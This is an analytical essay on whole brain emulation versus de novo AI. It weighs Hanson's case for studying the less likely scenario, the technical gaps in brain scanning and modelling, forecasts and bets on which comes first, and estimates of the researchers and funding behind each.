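# Whole brain emulation, de novo AI, and the case for studying the less likely scenario

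## The two scenarios and Hanson's argument

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make an intelligent machine by copying a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model it in software and run the model on a computer. If the copy were good enough, the software would think, remember and decide much as the person did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Most people who compare routes to human-level machine intelligence expect it to come from systems that engineers design or train without copying anyone's brain, as they do with today's language models. This route is usually called de novo AI, or AI "from scratch".

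The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, spent years studying whole brain emulation and published a book about it in 2016. Many people told him that he had picked the wrong future. He answered that a less likely future can still deserve more attention than it gets. His answer raises the general question of how people who study the future should divide their time between more and less likely scenarios.

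### Copying a brain, borrowing from one, or doing without

Hanson explains emulation with a familiar computing problem. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old machine. A programmer who wants to use it on a new one can watch the program, guess how it works and write another that behaves the same way. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new machine imitate the old one, and run the original program unchanged without understanding it. As Hanson told the science writer Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, brain emulation would take the second approach with the software in a human head. It would require scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers. Hanson thought none of these was good enough yet, but expected all of them to be within roughly a century.

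*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how scanning works now. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then follows the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. But an electron microscope picks up very little about the molecules at a synapse, which help determine how strongly one cell drives the next, so a scan needs chemical detail too.

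A wiring map doesn't show what each cell does with the signals it receives. Models of this range from simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold to equations that track the behaviour of the cell's ion channels. Hanson thinks it is enough to know how each cell type processes signals, because engineers could then assemble the brain without knowing why it thinks. Zanichelli and colleagues think this step is harder, because the models also need recordings from living brains, first to supply values that the wiring doesn't determine and later to check the result. Nobody can yet reliably infer a cell's function from its structure. Memory and the links between chips now limit simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain more than raw computing speed does.

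Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that only gives the right outputs a "simulation". Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write in the diarist's voice and repeat her opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would recall the memory, or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like. A looser definition is enough for Hanson's argument: an emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. Hanson calls such a mind an "em".

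Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with two other routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. In de novo AI, programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence, which mainly requires computing hardware and AI research. Neuromorphic AI borrows key features of the human brain's architecture without copying any particular person's brain, so it requires hardware and neuroscience. Emulation also requires neuroscience, but its builders need accurate details of the brain and can manage with less understanding of the principles by which brains work than neuromorphic designers need. Emulation presumably requires more hardware too, because it has to reproduce many details that a neuromorphic designer could leave out.

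The line between ems and other brain-like designs is not always clear. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked what exactly would separate them, citing convolutional networks, a standard image-recognition tool that loosely follows the brain's visual cortex. Another commenter described an emulated firefighter whose makers had removed fear, pain, the need for sleep and every interest except fighting fires. The answer in the thread, evidently Hanson's, was that this would still be an em, because anything that starts from a working simulation of one person's brain remains an em even after substantial changes. This definition depends on a system's origin, so a convolutional network would not be an em however closely it came to resemble the visual cortex.

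### What *The Age of Em* set out to do

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that emulations ("ems") are cheap to make and asks what kind of world follows. He applies standard results from physics, economics, psychology and other fields in turn until the answers form a consistent picture. He adopts an outcome if it looks clearly likelier than the others, and if several look about equally likely, he tends to take the one that is easiest to analyse. In the resulting world, ems do nearly all the work, for wages close to the cost of their hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander remarked in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that the detail runs from cooling pipes to swear words.

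This is scenario study, which means working out what would follow if a given technology arrived. Hanson did not offer the result as a forecast, and gave less than one chance in a thousand that events would match his exact account. He still expected the analysis to be useful in many similar futures, in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held and at least 10 per cent whether or not they held.

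Hanson's most disputed assumption is that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. This would leave a substantial period in which employers want em labour. Readers who expect de novo AI to come first will reject this assumption and may well conclude that the rest of the book is pointless.

### The complaint and the reply

Plenty of people did conclude that. In "Idea Talkers Clump", a post on his blog in 2016, Hanson wrote that he kept meeting people who were "mad at me, indignant even, for studying the wrong scenario". They expected the first human-level AI to come from explicitly written code, a category in which he included machine learning. Book and Sword's *Why Does Research Clump?*, a response by an ancient historian, quotes his answer at length. It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

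1. Thinkers give the de novo scenario at least one hundred times as much attention as they give emulation.
2. De novo AI is probably not more than one hundred times as likely as emulation to come first.
3. Returns diminish. The first people to study a scenario pick the easy results, and after many have worked on it the next effort adds less.
4. Critical mass matters little. Some subjects pay off only once enough people work on them, but Hanson saw little evidence that future scenarios are like that.
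5. Therefore, even if emulation had only 1 per cent of its rival's chance, much more than 1 per cent of thinkers should study it.

Hanson said the conclusion holds if the goal is better understanding, but he doubted that this is most thinkers' main goal, since he thought they were keener to join bandwagons. In the book he assumed that emulation would come first, but in the post he conceded a good deal by defending the work even if it probably would not.

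The passages that Book and Sword quotes don't support the hundredfold gap in attention with a count or the odds with a forecast. Some readers were willing to bet on the odds. One offered Hanson a bet in which he would receive $1,000 if ems came first and pay $10 if other AI did. Those stakes are fair if ems have about one chance in a hundred of coming first, so someone eager to offer them presumably thinks the chance is lower. The discussion then stalled over what counts as an em, who would judge, and whether either party would live to collect.

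Hanson based his claim of diminishing returns on his own experience of seeing returns fall sharply while he was still working on the book. This is thin evidence, because a second author with different training might not run short of new results as he did. And if the easy results about emulation did run out within a single book, the next person to study the subject has missed them. Hanson could answer that the easy results about the rival scenario must have run out long ago, since so many more people work on it, and that only the comparison between the two matters. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how returns fall across a whole field, which one man's experience of writing a book does little to show.

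Readers also resisted the premise about critical mass. A commenter asked whether the gain from opening up new ground really exceeds the gain from agglomeration, the advantage of working among many others. The historian at Book and Sword suggests it might not, because people are bad at seeing the weak points of their own ideas, and progress is much more likely where a community proposes rival views and criticises them. A scenario with a single serious student lacks that check. Hanson seems to have felt the lack himself. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he told Klein (2016) that he hoped experts in each field would read the book and publicly declare it a mostly reasonable application of their basic results. Still, a few dozen critics might be enough to provide that check, far fewer than the number of people who study the other scenario.

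Hanson gave Horgan a simpler version of the argument. If the future is important enough for one hundred books that explore scenarios, then every scenario with at least a 1 per cent chance deserves a book. A 1 per cent scenario would then get 1 per cent of the books, a share equal to its probability. This is a more modest demand than the one in "Idea Talkers Clump", which would give such a scenario much more than that.

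### The next researcher and the ideal division

Hanson makes two claims in his reply that are easy to confuse. The first is that one more researcher would add more by studying emulation, because so many people already study the de novo scenario. The second is that if all researchers could be assigned afresh, the split between the two scenarios should be more even than their odds. The hundredfold gap in attention matters only to the first claim. The line about 1 per cent of thinkers belongs to the second, and its truth doesn't depend on how many people already study each scenario.

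The claim about the next researcher can hold while the claim about the ideal division fails. A case comes from aleph.se's *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a post by Anders Sandberg, who had written a roadmap for brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2008. Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition and tried it on a simple model in which the value of studying a scenario grows with the square root of the effort. To his surprise, when he let the planners in the model know the true odds, they did best by leaning towards the likelier scenarios, and by leaning further than the odds themselves did. The best division followed roughly the square of the probabilities. (He came round to spreading effort widely once he supposed that the planners did not know the odds.)

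Suppose de novo AI is five times as likely as emulation to come first. In Sandberg's model, the best split is then about 25 researchers on de novo AI to 1 on emulation. This is more lopsided than the odds, so the claim about the ideal division is false. But if the actual split is 100 to 1, the next researcher does about twice as much good on emulation. If the two were equally likely to come first, a newcomer would do a tenth as much good on de novo AI as on emulation, because a hundred times as many people already work on it. The five-to-one odds raise that to half as much.

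The ideal split of research effort can also be more even than the odds when the next researcher should still work on the likelier scenario. If de novo AI were a million times as likely as emulation, and returns fell so steeply that the ideal split was 1,000 to 1, that split would be far more even than the odds. But a field divided 100 to 1 would already be giving emulation too large a share, so the next researcher should work on de novo AI.

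Hanson was only choosing his own subject, so he needed only the claim about what the next researcher should study. That claim will go out of date sooner than the one about the ideal division of researchers. It depends on a rough guess about who was working on what in 2016, and it weakens slightly each time someone follows the advice. A funder who plans to support the study of emulation for years also needs a view on the ideal division, to know when to stop.

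### Studying a scenario and building the technology

Hanson's reply concerns people who work out what a future would be like. People who build brain scanners or model neurons do a different job, and we can infer little about the size of one group from the size of the other. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and their own report is technical and does not cover social questions. Hanson told Klein, "I'm not advocating for this world". He also looked beyond emulation, proposing to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that he spend three years analysing a future in which human-level AI grows out of the steady accumulation of software. In that proposal he distinguished predicting likely outcomes from recommending choices, and classed his own project as prediction.

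The reply does not easily transfer to an argument for building emulations. Studying a scenario doesn't require changing its odds, but a programme to build emulations is an attempt to change them, so its value depends heavily on whether the world would be better off if emulations came first. Eth thinks it would, partly because a copied person would keep compassion and other human values, so he wants to speed up emulation. He also warns that research towards emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead, and he accepts Bostrom's view that this is the most dangerous of the three routes.

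Critical mass also matters more for building emulations than for studying them. Hanson could write a useful book more or less alone, but Zanichelli and colleagues think that the next stage of emulation research needs large, coordinated efforts with reliable long-term funding. Half of an emulation would not do half of a person's work, though neuroscientists and doctors might find good uses for the parts.

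## How likely emulation is to come first

Hanson supposed that de novo AI is at most about a hundred times as likely as emulation to come first. Ten years later, we have more evidence, including AI progress that he did not expect and a detailed survey of brain research.

### What an emulation still lacks

Most of the numbers come from three linked works. The first is the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons, who led that survey, turned it into a roadmap with costs and dates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong writer djbinder, draws on both and relies heavily on the language model Claude for its rough calculations. Because the later two works build on the first, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate studies would be.

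Emulating a brain starts with scanning it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 170 trillion synapses, and a microscope needs a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres to tell the synapses apart. Since 1986 researchers have mapped the complete wiring of ten worms, with about 300 neurons each, and two fruit flies, with about 140,000 each. In mammals they have mapped about a cubic millimetre at a time. A mouse brain is 500 times larger, and a human brain more than a million times larger. djbinder calculates that one of today's best electron microscopes would need 80 years to scan a mouse brain and 190,000 years to scan a human brain. The human scan would cost around $100 billion.

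Expansion microscopy can add some of the chemical detail that electron microscopes miss. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then make out synapses, and fluorescent antibodies can mark several proteins at once. At present the method is even slower than electron microscopy. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Much faster optics exist but don't yet resolve enough detail. djbinder thinks that if somebody could combine them with the best tissue preparation, the time would drop to 16,000 years and the cost to about $4 billion. The cost of scanning a human brain is therefore uncertain by a factor of 25, and nobody has yet finished scanning a mouse brain.

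Estimates differ on when somebody will map the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Schons sees a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews from a neuroscience centre at MIT, gives an estimate of 10 to 15 years. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Slicing destroys the brain, so if a protein that nobody stained for turns out to matter, the information is lost. For that reason djbinder expects researchers to practise on at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before they attempt a human one.

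Software then traces the neurons in the images to make a wiring map, and people correct its errors. Correcting one neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes for a fly and, according to Schons, 40 hours or more for a mouse. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron. Even at that lower rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts the human work about eightyfold. If the same reduction held for a whole human brain, the work would still take nearly 4 billion hours, or a year for about two million people.

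Costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but for rodents, checking alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that getting a whole brain for a billion dollars would require the full price to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. AI helps more with tracing than with any other part of emulation, and many specialists expect software to do nearly all of the tracing soon.

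Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the animal. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain. Modellers also need recordings of living neurons, which are scarce. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons, for a few minutes, while the animal is held still. When it crawls, researchers can record less than a third. In larval zebrafish they can watch nearly the whole brain, but nobody has yet recorded every neuron of any animal in enough detail to pick out single electrical spikes.

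In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons some 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons puts the requirement at 14 billion a second for a whole mouse brain and 17.2 trillion for a human one, so the best recordings fall short by factors of about 700 and 860,000. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that such capabilities have grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, recordings would reach the human figure in about 85 years. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in total, which would shorten the wait to about 50 years. Researchers hope to avoid that wait by inferring how neurons behave from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, which is much easier to collect. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

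The model that comes closest to an emulated fly still falls far short of one. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built it from the fly's complete wiring diagram. They fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court, learn or sing.

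The brain's size is less of an obstacle. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, at a resolution a million times coarser than a cell. They learned little about any actual person's brain from the simulation, even though it had the right number of neurons.

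Even if researchers solved all of this, the emulated brain wouldn't be able to learn. The equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds are well established. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days and weeks. BAAIWorm, which djbinder considers the most advanced simulation of a whole animal, reproduces the worm's basic movements with synapses of fixed strength. It can't learn, and it doesn't represent any individual worm. A human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

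Nobody knows the rules for the slower changes well enough to add them. The microscopes that resolve synapses in detail work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't watch a synapse change. They have formulas that fit laboratory experiments on learning, but don't know whether these hold during natural brain activity. Small errors in the rules could matter, since drugs that alter brain chemistry only slightly can change a person's memory or mood. djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble someone after long exposure to a drug, recognisably the same person but with a different personality and way of learning. To find the rules by experiment, researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine the results. Nobody knows whether this would take closer to a million measurements, which would cost about $100 million, or a hundred million, which would cost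 $5 billion to $10 billion.

This last gap matters more for Hanson's scenario than for most uses of the technology, because his scenario depends on ems doing nearly all the jobs, and an em who forgets this morning's instructions can't hold one. A neuroscientist can still learn a good deal from a model that can't form new memories.

### Dates for each technology

AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, gives a median estimate of 2064 for when emulation technology first becomes available. Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could come in three to eight years. If it does, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and allows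 another 20 to 50 years for the human brain.

Schons also expects the first human model to combine data from many people and have no particular person's memories or personality. That would not be an em by Hanson's definition, so ems should arrive later than Schons's dates. Schons's interest in the subject may also make him more hopeful than most neuroscientists. In a talk that the McGovern Institute quotes, Deng said that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions emulation, while he tends to get suspicious looks in Boston.

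Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on the definition. In July 2026, the AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where the public can post forecasts, included two long-running ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, published more conservative forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

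| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, reported by AISafety.info | Technology for whole brain emulation first available | Median 2064 |
| Schons | First convincing model of a human brain, though not of a particular person | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a set of tests including conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
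| Metaculus | General AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| djbinder | AGI, without a stated definition | Within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10 |

Most of the AGI dates fall well before the emulation dates. djbinder overstates the gap in seeing essentially no overlap between the two, since Schons's optimistic date for emulation is about the same as the experts' median for AGI. However, the experts' definition of AGI is so demanding that an emulation of an ordinary office worker would not meet it.

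The chance that emulation comes first depends on how uncertain each date is, not just on the gap between the medians. Suppose the median for AGI is 10 years away and the median for emulation is 38 years away. Suppose AGI has a two-in-three chance of arriving within a factor of two of its median (5 to 20 years), and emulation has the same chance of arriving within a factor of one and a half (about 25 to 57 years). If the two dates are independent and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, emulation comes first about 5 per cent of the time. If those factors widen to four and two while the medians stay the same, the chance rises to about 19 per cent.

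The arrival dates of emulation and AGI are probably not independent. Better AI speeds up neuron tracing, and a world war would delay both technologies. If the dates have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that emulation comes first falls from 19 per cent to about 12. Emulation comes first only if AGI is late and emulation is not, which is less likely when the two dates move together.

The chance that AGI arrives very late therefore matters more than the median forecast date. The institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that this happens later or never. If that is independent of Sandberg's even chance of emulation by 2064, emulation has at least a 10 per cent chance of coming first. This estimate is probably too high, because if AI had made so little progress by 2100, computing and science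 in general might well have slowed, and emulation depends on both.

### Why Hanson expected slow AI

Hanson thought emulation would come before ordinary AI. He expected emulation within about a century, an estimate he also gave in a 2016 interview, Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*. To gauge the pace of ordinary AI, he liked to ask researchers how far their field had come in the past 20 years, a habit that the Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile *Robin Hanson* also mentions. He reported that they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the full advance to human ability would take two to four centuries. A later summary of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, still placed the next great speed-up in economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

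The method requires researchers to judge how far their programs still have to go, which they may not know even if they know how much the programs have improved. The projection fails if the pace of progress changes, as it has. In 2016 no program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject or write working software on request, and commercial products now do both. Hanson also bet on slow progress and lost, having predicted that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, put the annualised revenue of OpenAI, which makes those models, at $6 billion in 2024.

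Hanson can reply that AI has much further to go than its test scores suggest, because he judges it by how much of the world's income it takes over. In 2019 he pointed out that human brains still earned more than half of that income, far more than the cost of all computer hardware and software. Wages are still far larger than spending on AI. But income lags ability because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so this measure will tend to show AGI arriving later than it does.

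Hanson gave another reason for favoring emulation when he bet Joshua Fox on which kind of AGI would dominate first. He argued that languages, cities and legal codes have adapted in great detail to their surroundings, and that replacing one from scratch takes so much work that people nearly always modify what they have. The human mind is an especially intricate case, and the world economy has adapted to it. A machine that copies all the mind's details should therefore have a strong advantage over one whose makers must reinvent them.

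Language models weaken this argument in a way that Hanson did not foresee. Their developers trained them on an enormous quantity of human writing, and the models picked up much of what people know without anyone reinventing it or scanning a brain. Hanson could answer that writing holds only a small part of what is in a person's head, as Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate with their diary example. That's true, but to come first, de novo AI only has to inherit enough to do the work.

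In "Why Age of Em Will Happen", a 2019 post in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson also argued that no single team is likely to "invent" AGI through one or two key insights, because advances in computer science have been about as small and frequent as those in most other fields. This claim has held up fairly well. Several companies have improved their models step by step, and rivals have usually caught up with the leader within months. But gradual progress can still be fast, and many companies making steady improvements can reach AGI before emulation, just as one company with a brilliant idea can.

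In the same post, Hanson raised his estimate that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to the future, whatever else happened, from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent. (Other quotations of the book give the earlier figure as 10 per cent.) His claim concerned the period after ems become as cheap as a typical human worker, and he thought the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income soon after they appeared. He could be right about that even if AGI had arrived first, so the 80 per cent is not his estimate that ems will come first. AISafety.info reports that as of 2024 he still expected ems before other forms of *cheap* AGI, which leaves open the possibility that an expensive AGI could arrive earlier.

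### Two bets on the order

Hanson's bet with Fox shows how hard it is to define "first". They agreed to settle it when human-level machines routinely control more computing power than ordinary human brains do, counting each brain as an equivalent amount of hardware. If emulation-based machines control more of that power than other AGI does, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund has become. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox the same sum. For mixed designs, they ask whether the winning system is closer to an emulation of the cell connections in one human brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals.

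The bet depends on which technology dominates, and that may not be the one that arrives first. If AGI arrived in 2035 but remained rare, and ems then overtook it, Hanson would win even though his critics had been right about the order. He offered even odds, so he presumably gave ems at least an even chance of dominating.

Robin Hanson's bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, is on the plainer question of whether ems will come before de novo AGI. Barnett posted the question on Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024 the site's community forecast, from 71 people, gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning. No other forecast addresses the order so directly. But 71 is a small number, people who forecast AI for fun may lean towards early dates, and forecasters who should have entered 1 or 6 per cent instead of 3 may not find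 out for decades.

### What could put emulation first

If AGI would otherwise arrive in the 2030s and emulation in the 2060s, governments would have to halt AI development for about 30 years for emulation to come first. The halt would have to cover every country able to build AGI, while letting brain research continue. Emulation researchers also use AI to trace neurons and need many computer chips to run their models, so rules strict enough to stop AGI might slow emulation as well. djbinder thinks a global moratorium long enough for emulation to mature is unlikely. A halt that began only after AGI had arrived would give emulation time to catch up, but AGI would still have come first.

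More money would speed up some of the work. Laboratories can divide a scan among many microscopes, so twelve times as many microscopes can finish it in a twelfth of the time, apart from a few weeks of chemical preparation. djbinder accepts that funding on the scale of today's AI spending, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will provide it before AGI. Other work has to happen in order. Researchers need to learn from worms, flies and fish which biological details matter before they know what to record in a mouse, and they need a working mouse emulation before they can sensibly destroy a human brain to scan it. Schons doubts that even AI can speed up such a long chain of steps as much as AI enthusiasts expect.

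Heavy spending on emulation could also help neuromorphic AI to arrive first. AISafety.info compares the question to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machine would copy a bird. An engineer with a mostly working mechanical bird would have learned enough about flight to build a simpler fixed-wing aeroplane. Hanson meant his comparison with a software emulator to avoid this difficulty, since the programmer copies the old machine without understanding the program it runs. But modellers now have to find out how each kind of neuron responds and how its synapses learn, and designers of brain-like AI could use the same knowledge.

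Emulation seems most likely to come first if AI progress stalls for a long time. Today's methods might stop improving before they reach AGI, and the missing idea might take decades to find. Hanson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and some researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts expect AGI to take a long time, perhaps more than a century. AI that stopped improving today would still be good at tracing neurons and helping in laboratories, so a stall would delay AGI much more than emulation. But the stall would have to begin fairly soon and last into the 2060s or beyond, and emulation would have to succeed in the meantime.

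### If AGI arrives first and builds emulations

AGI could bring emulation much closer. It would make tracing neurons almost free and could design better experiments, but cells would not grow any faster. djbinder estimates how long the remaining work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature and researchers would probably need at least two batches. Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Most of these steps depend on the one before, so the total is between 7 and 20 months. djbinder's own summary is more cautious, saying that emulation is achievable several years after AGI but probably not several months after.

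The lower end of this range is more reliable than the upper end. Cell growth and chemistry take time however clever the planner is, but delays have no obvious limit. An error in the rules for long-term memory might appear only after an emulation had run for months. People would also have to want emulations enough to pay for them. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, and a society that already had cheap AGI might not bother.

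Whether ems will ever exist is therefore a very different question from whether they will come first. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can also expect ems before 2040 while giving them almost no chance of coming first. Those ems would arrive in a world quite unlike the one in Hanson's book, because he assumed that other AI would still be less than halfway to human abilities.

### A range of odds

The chance that emulation comes first depends on two things, which can be given rough probabilities, although these are judgements based on this evidence and not any forecaster's own numbers. First, for emulation to have a realistic chance, a stall or a halt must keep AI short of AGI into the 2060s. A probability of 10 to 25 per cent seems reasonable for that. Most Metaculus forecasters would probably choose a lower number, and the institute's experts, who define AGI more strictly, a higher one. Second,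 somebody must emulate a particular person, including the ability to learn, before AI recovers. Given how little anyone knows about how synapses change, 10 to 40 per cent seems fair for that.

Multiplying the two gives emulation a 1 to 10 per cent chance of coming first, which means the odds against it are roughly between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. The 3 per cent on Metaculus falls inside this range. Hanson's premise that de novo AI is at most a hundred times as likely to come first barely holds at the lowest estimate and easily holds at the others. But it fails for anyone who is almost sure that AGI will arrive by 2040, because they should give emulation well under a 1 per cent chance.

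## Who works on each scenario, and why they crowd onto one

Hanson's advice to the next researcher depends on both the odds of each scenario and the gap in effort between them. He estimated that the gap is a hundredfold but gave no count. To check his estimate, we have to count the people who build AI systems or brain scanners separately from the people who work out what either technology would do to the world.

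### People who build each technology

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people work directly towards brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 if people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They say the numbers are hard to estimate. Schons also writes of a few hundred researchers, but he worked on the 2025 estimate, so his figure doesn't independently confirm it.

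Published headcounts for AI cover nearly everyone with a technical role, whether or not they are trying to build human-level AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, uses data from the company Zeki, which finds people through visible work such as papers, datasets and new models. For 2025 it lists 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries surveyed is about 523,000. China is not among them, although it publishes more AI research than any other country. *Talent In Talent Out*, interface's study of how AI workers move between countries, uses a looser definition and tracks more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals. It also leaves out China's domestic workforce.

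Most of these people do not work on anything like AGI. Many apply AI to medicine or teach computers to recognise images. A few companies do much of the work on the most advanced systems. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. If one in fifty of the 523,000 works on general-purpose systems, that makes about 10,000 people. The one in fifty is a guess, but a fair comparison with the 500 people who work directly on emulation has to exclude those who contribute to AGI only indirectly. A programmer who writes software to read X-rays contributes to AGI about as indirectly as a microscope designer contributes to emulation.

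### Money for each technology

According to Stanford HAI, corporate investment in AI came to $581.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. This includes mergers and acquisitions, in which much of the money goes to a company's previous owners rather than to new research. Private investment, such as venture capital, made up $344.7 billion of the total. Companies that make generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, received $170.9 billion of that.

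The series also leaves out a lot of spending. According to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), it excludes publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure. It therefore omits Google's spending on its own AI laboratories. It also omits the Chinese government's investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

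No government publishes a budget for emulation. One rough estimate puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $500 million. The neuroscience figure is too low. The BRAIN Initiative, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that develops tools for studying the brain, alone had $680 million in 2023, though this fell to $321 million by 2025. The NIH classes more than $10 billion of its annual spending as neuroscience, much of it on diseases. A worldwide total of $2 billion to $4 billion for basic neuroscience seems more plausible, or about $30 billion including research on diseases.

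The estimate for emulation is better supported, but it depends on what counts as emulation. In 2023 the NIH committed $150 million over five years to BRAIN CONNECTS, which develops methods for mapping the wiring of mammal brains. That is $30 million a year, enough to account for the whole estimate. But the NIH wants these maps for neuroscience and medicine, and has no plans to emulate anyone's brain. A range of $20 million to $100 million a year allows for some disagreement about which projects to include.

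### People who study the consequences

Far fewer people study what either technology would do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the full-time-equivalent staff of AI safety organisations. Its count for 2022 was about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. For 2025 it was about 600 and 500. A reader objected that dozens of organisations were missing, and the author promised to add those the reader had named. University economists who study AI and employment are presumably missing too.

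Most of the 600 technical researchers try to make AI systems behave safely. That work is closer to building the technology than to working out how it would affect wages or governments, so they only partly belong in a count of people who study consequences. The 500 others fit that count better, though some are campaigners rather than researchers.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for emulation. Hanson, Sandberg, Bostrom, Eth and a few others have written about its consequences, but nearly all of them have spent most of their careers on other subjects. Five full-time equivalent researchers is probably a generous guess. The number rises to perhaps 50 if we include everyone who studies digital minds (whether software could have experiences, and what people would owe it if it did). But much of that research is now about language models, and so belongs with de novo AI.

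### How the ratios compare with Hanson's hundred

The ratio can come out anywhere from 11 to 17,000, depending on the definitions:

| Measure | De novo AI | Emulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders, including related work on both sides | 523,000 | Under 5,000 | Over 100 |
| Builders, direct work only | 10,000 (a guess) | Under 500 | Over 20 |
| Builders, all AI against direct emulation work | 523,000 | Under 500 | Over 1,000 |
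| Builders, widest AI count against direct emulation work | 1.6 million | Under 500 | Over 3,200 |
| Money, private investment against emulation funding | $344.7 billion | $20–100 million | 3,400 to 17,000 |
| Money, private investment against basic neuroscience | $344.7 billion | $2–4 billion | 90 to 170 |
| Money, private investment against all neuroscience | $344.7 billion | $30 billion | 11 |
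| Scenario study, without technical AI safety | 500 | 5 (a guess) | 100 |
| Scenario study, with technical AI safety | 1,100 | 5 (a guess) | 220 |
| Scenario study, with all digital-minds research under emulation | 1,100 | 50 (a guess) | 22 |

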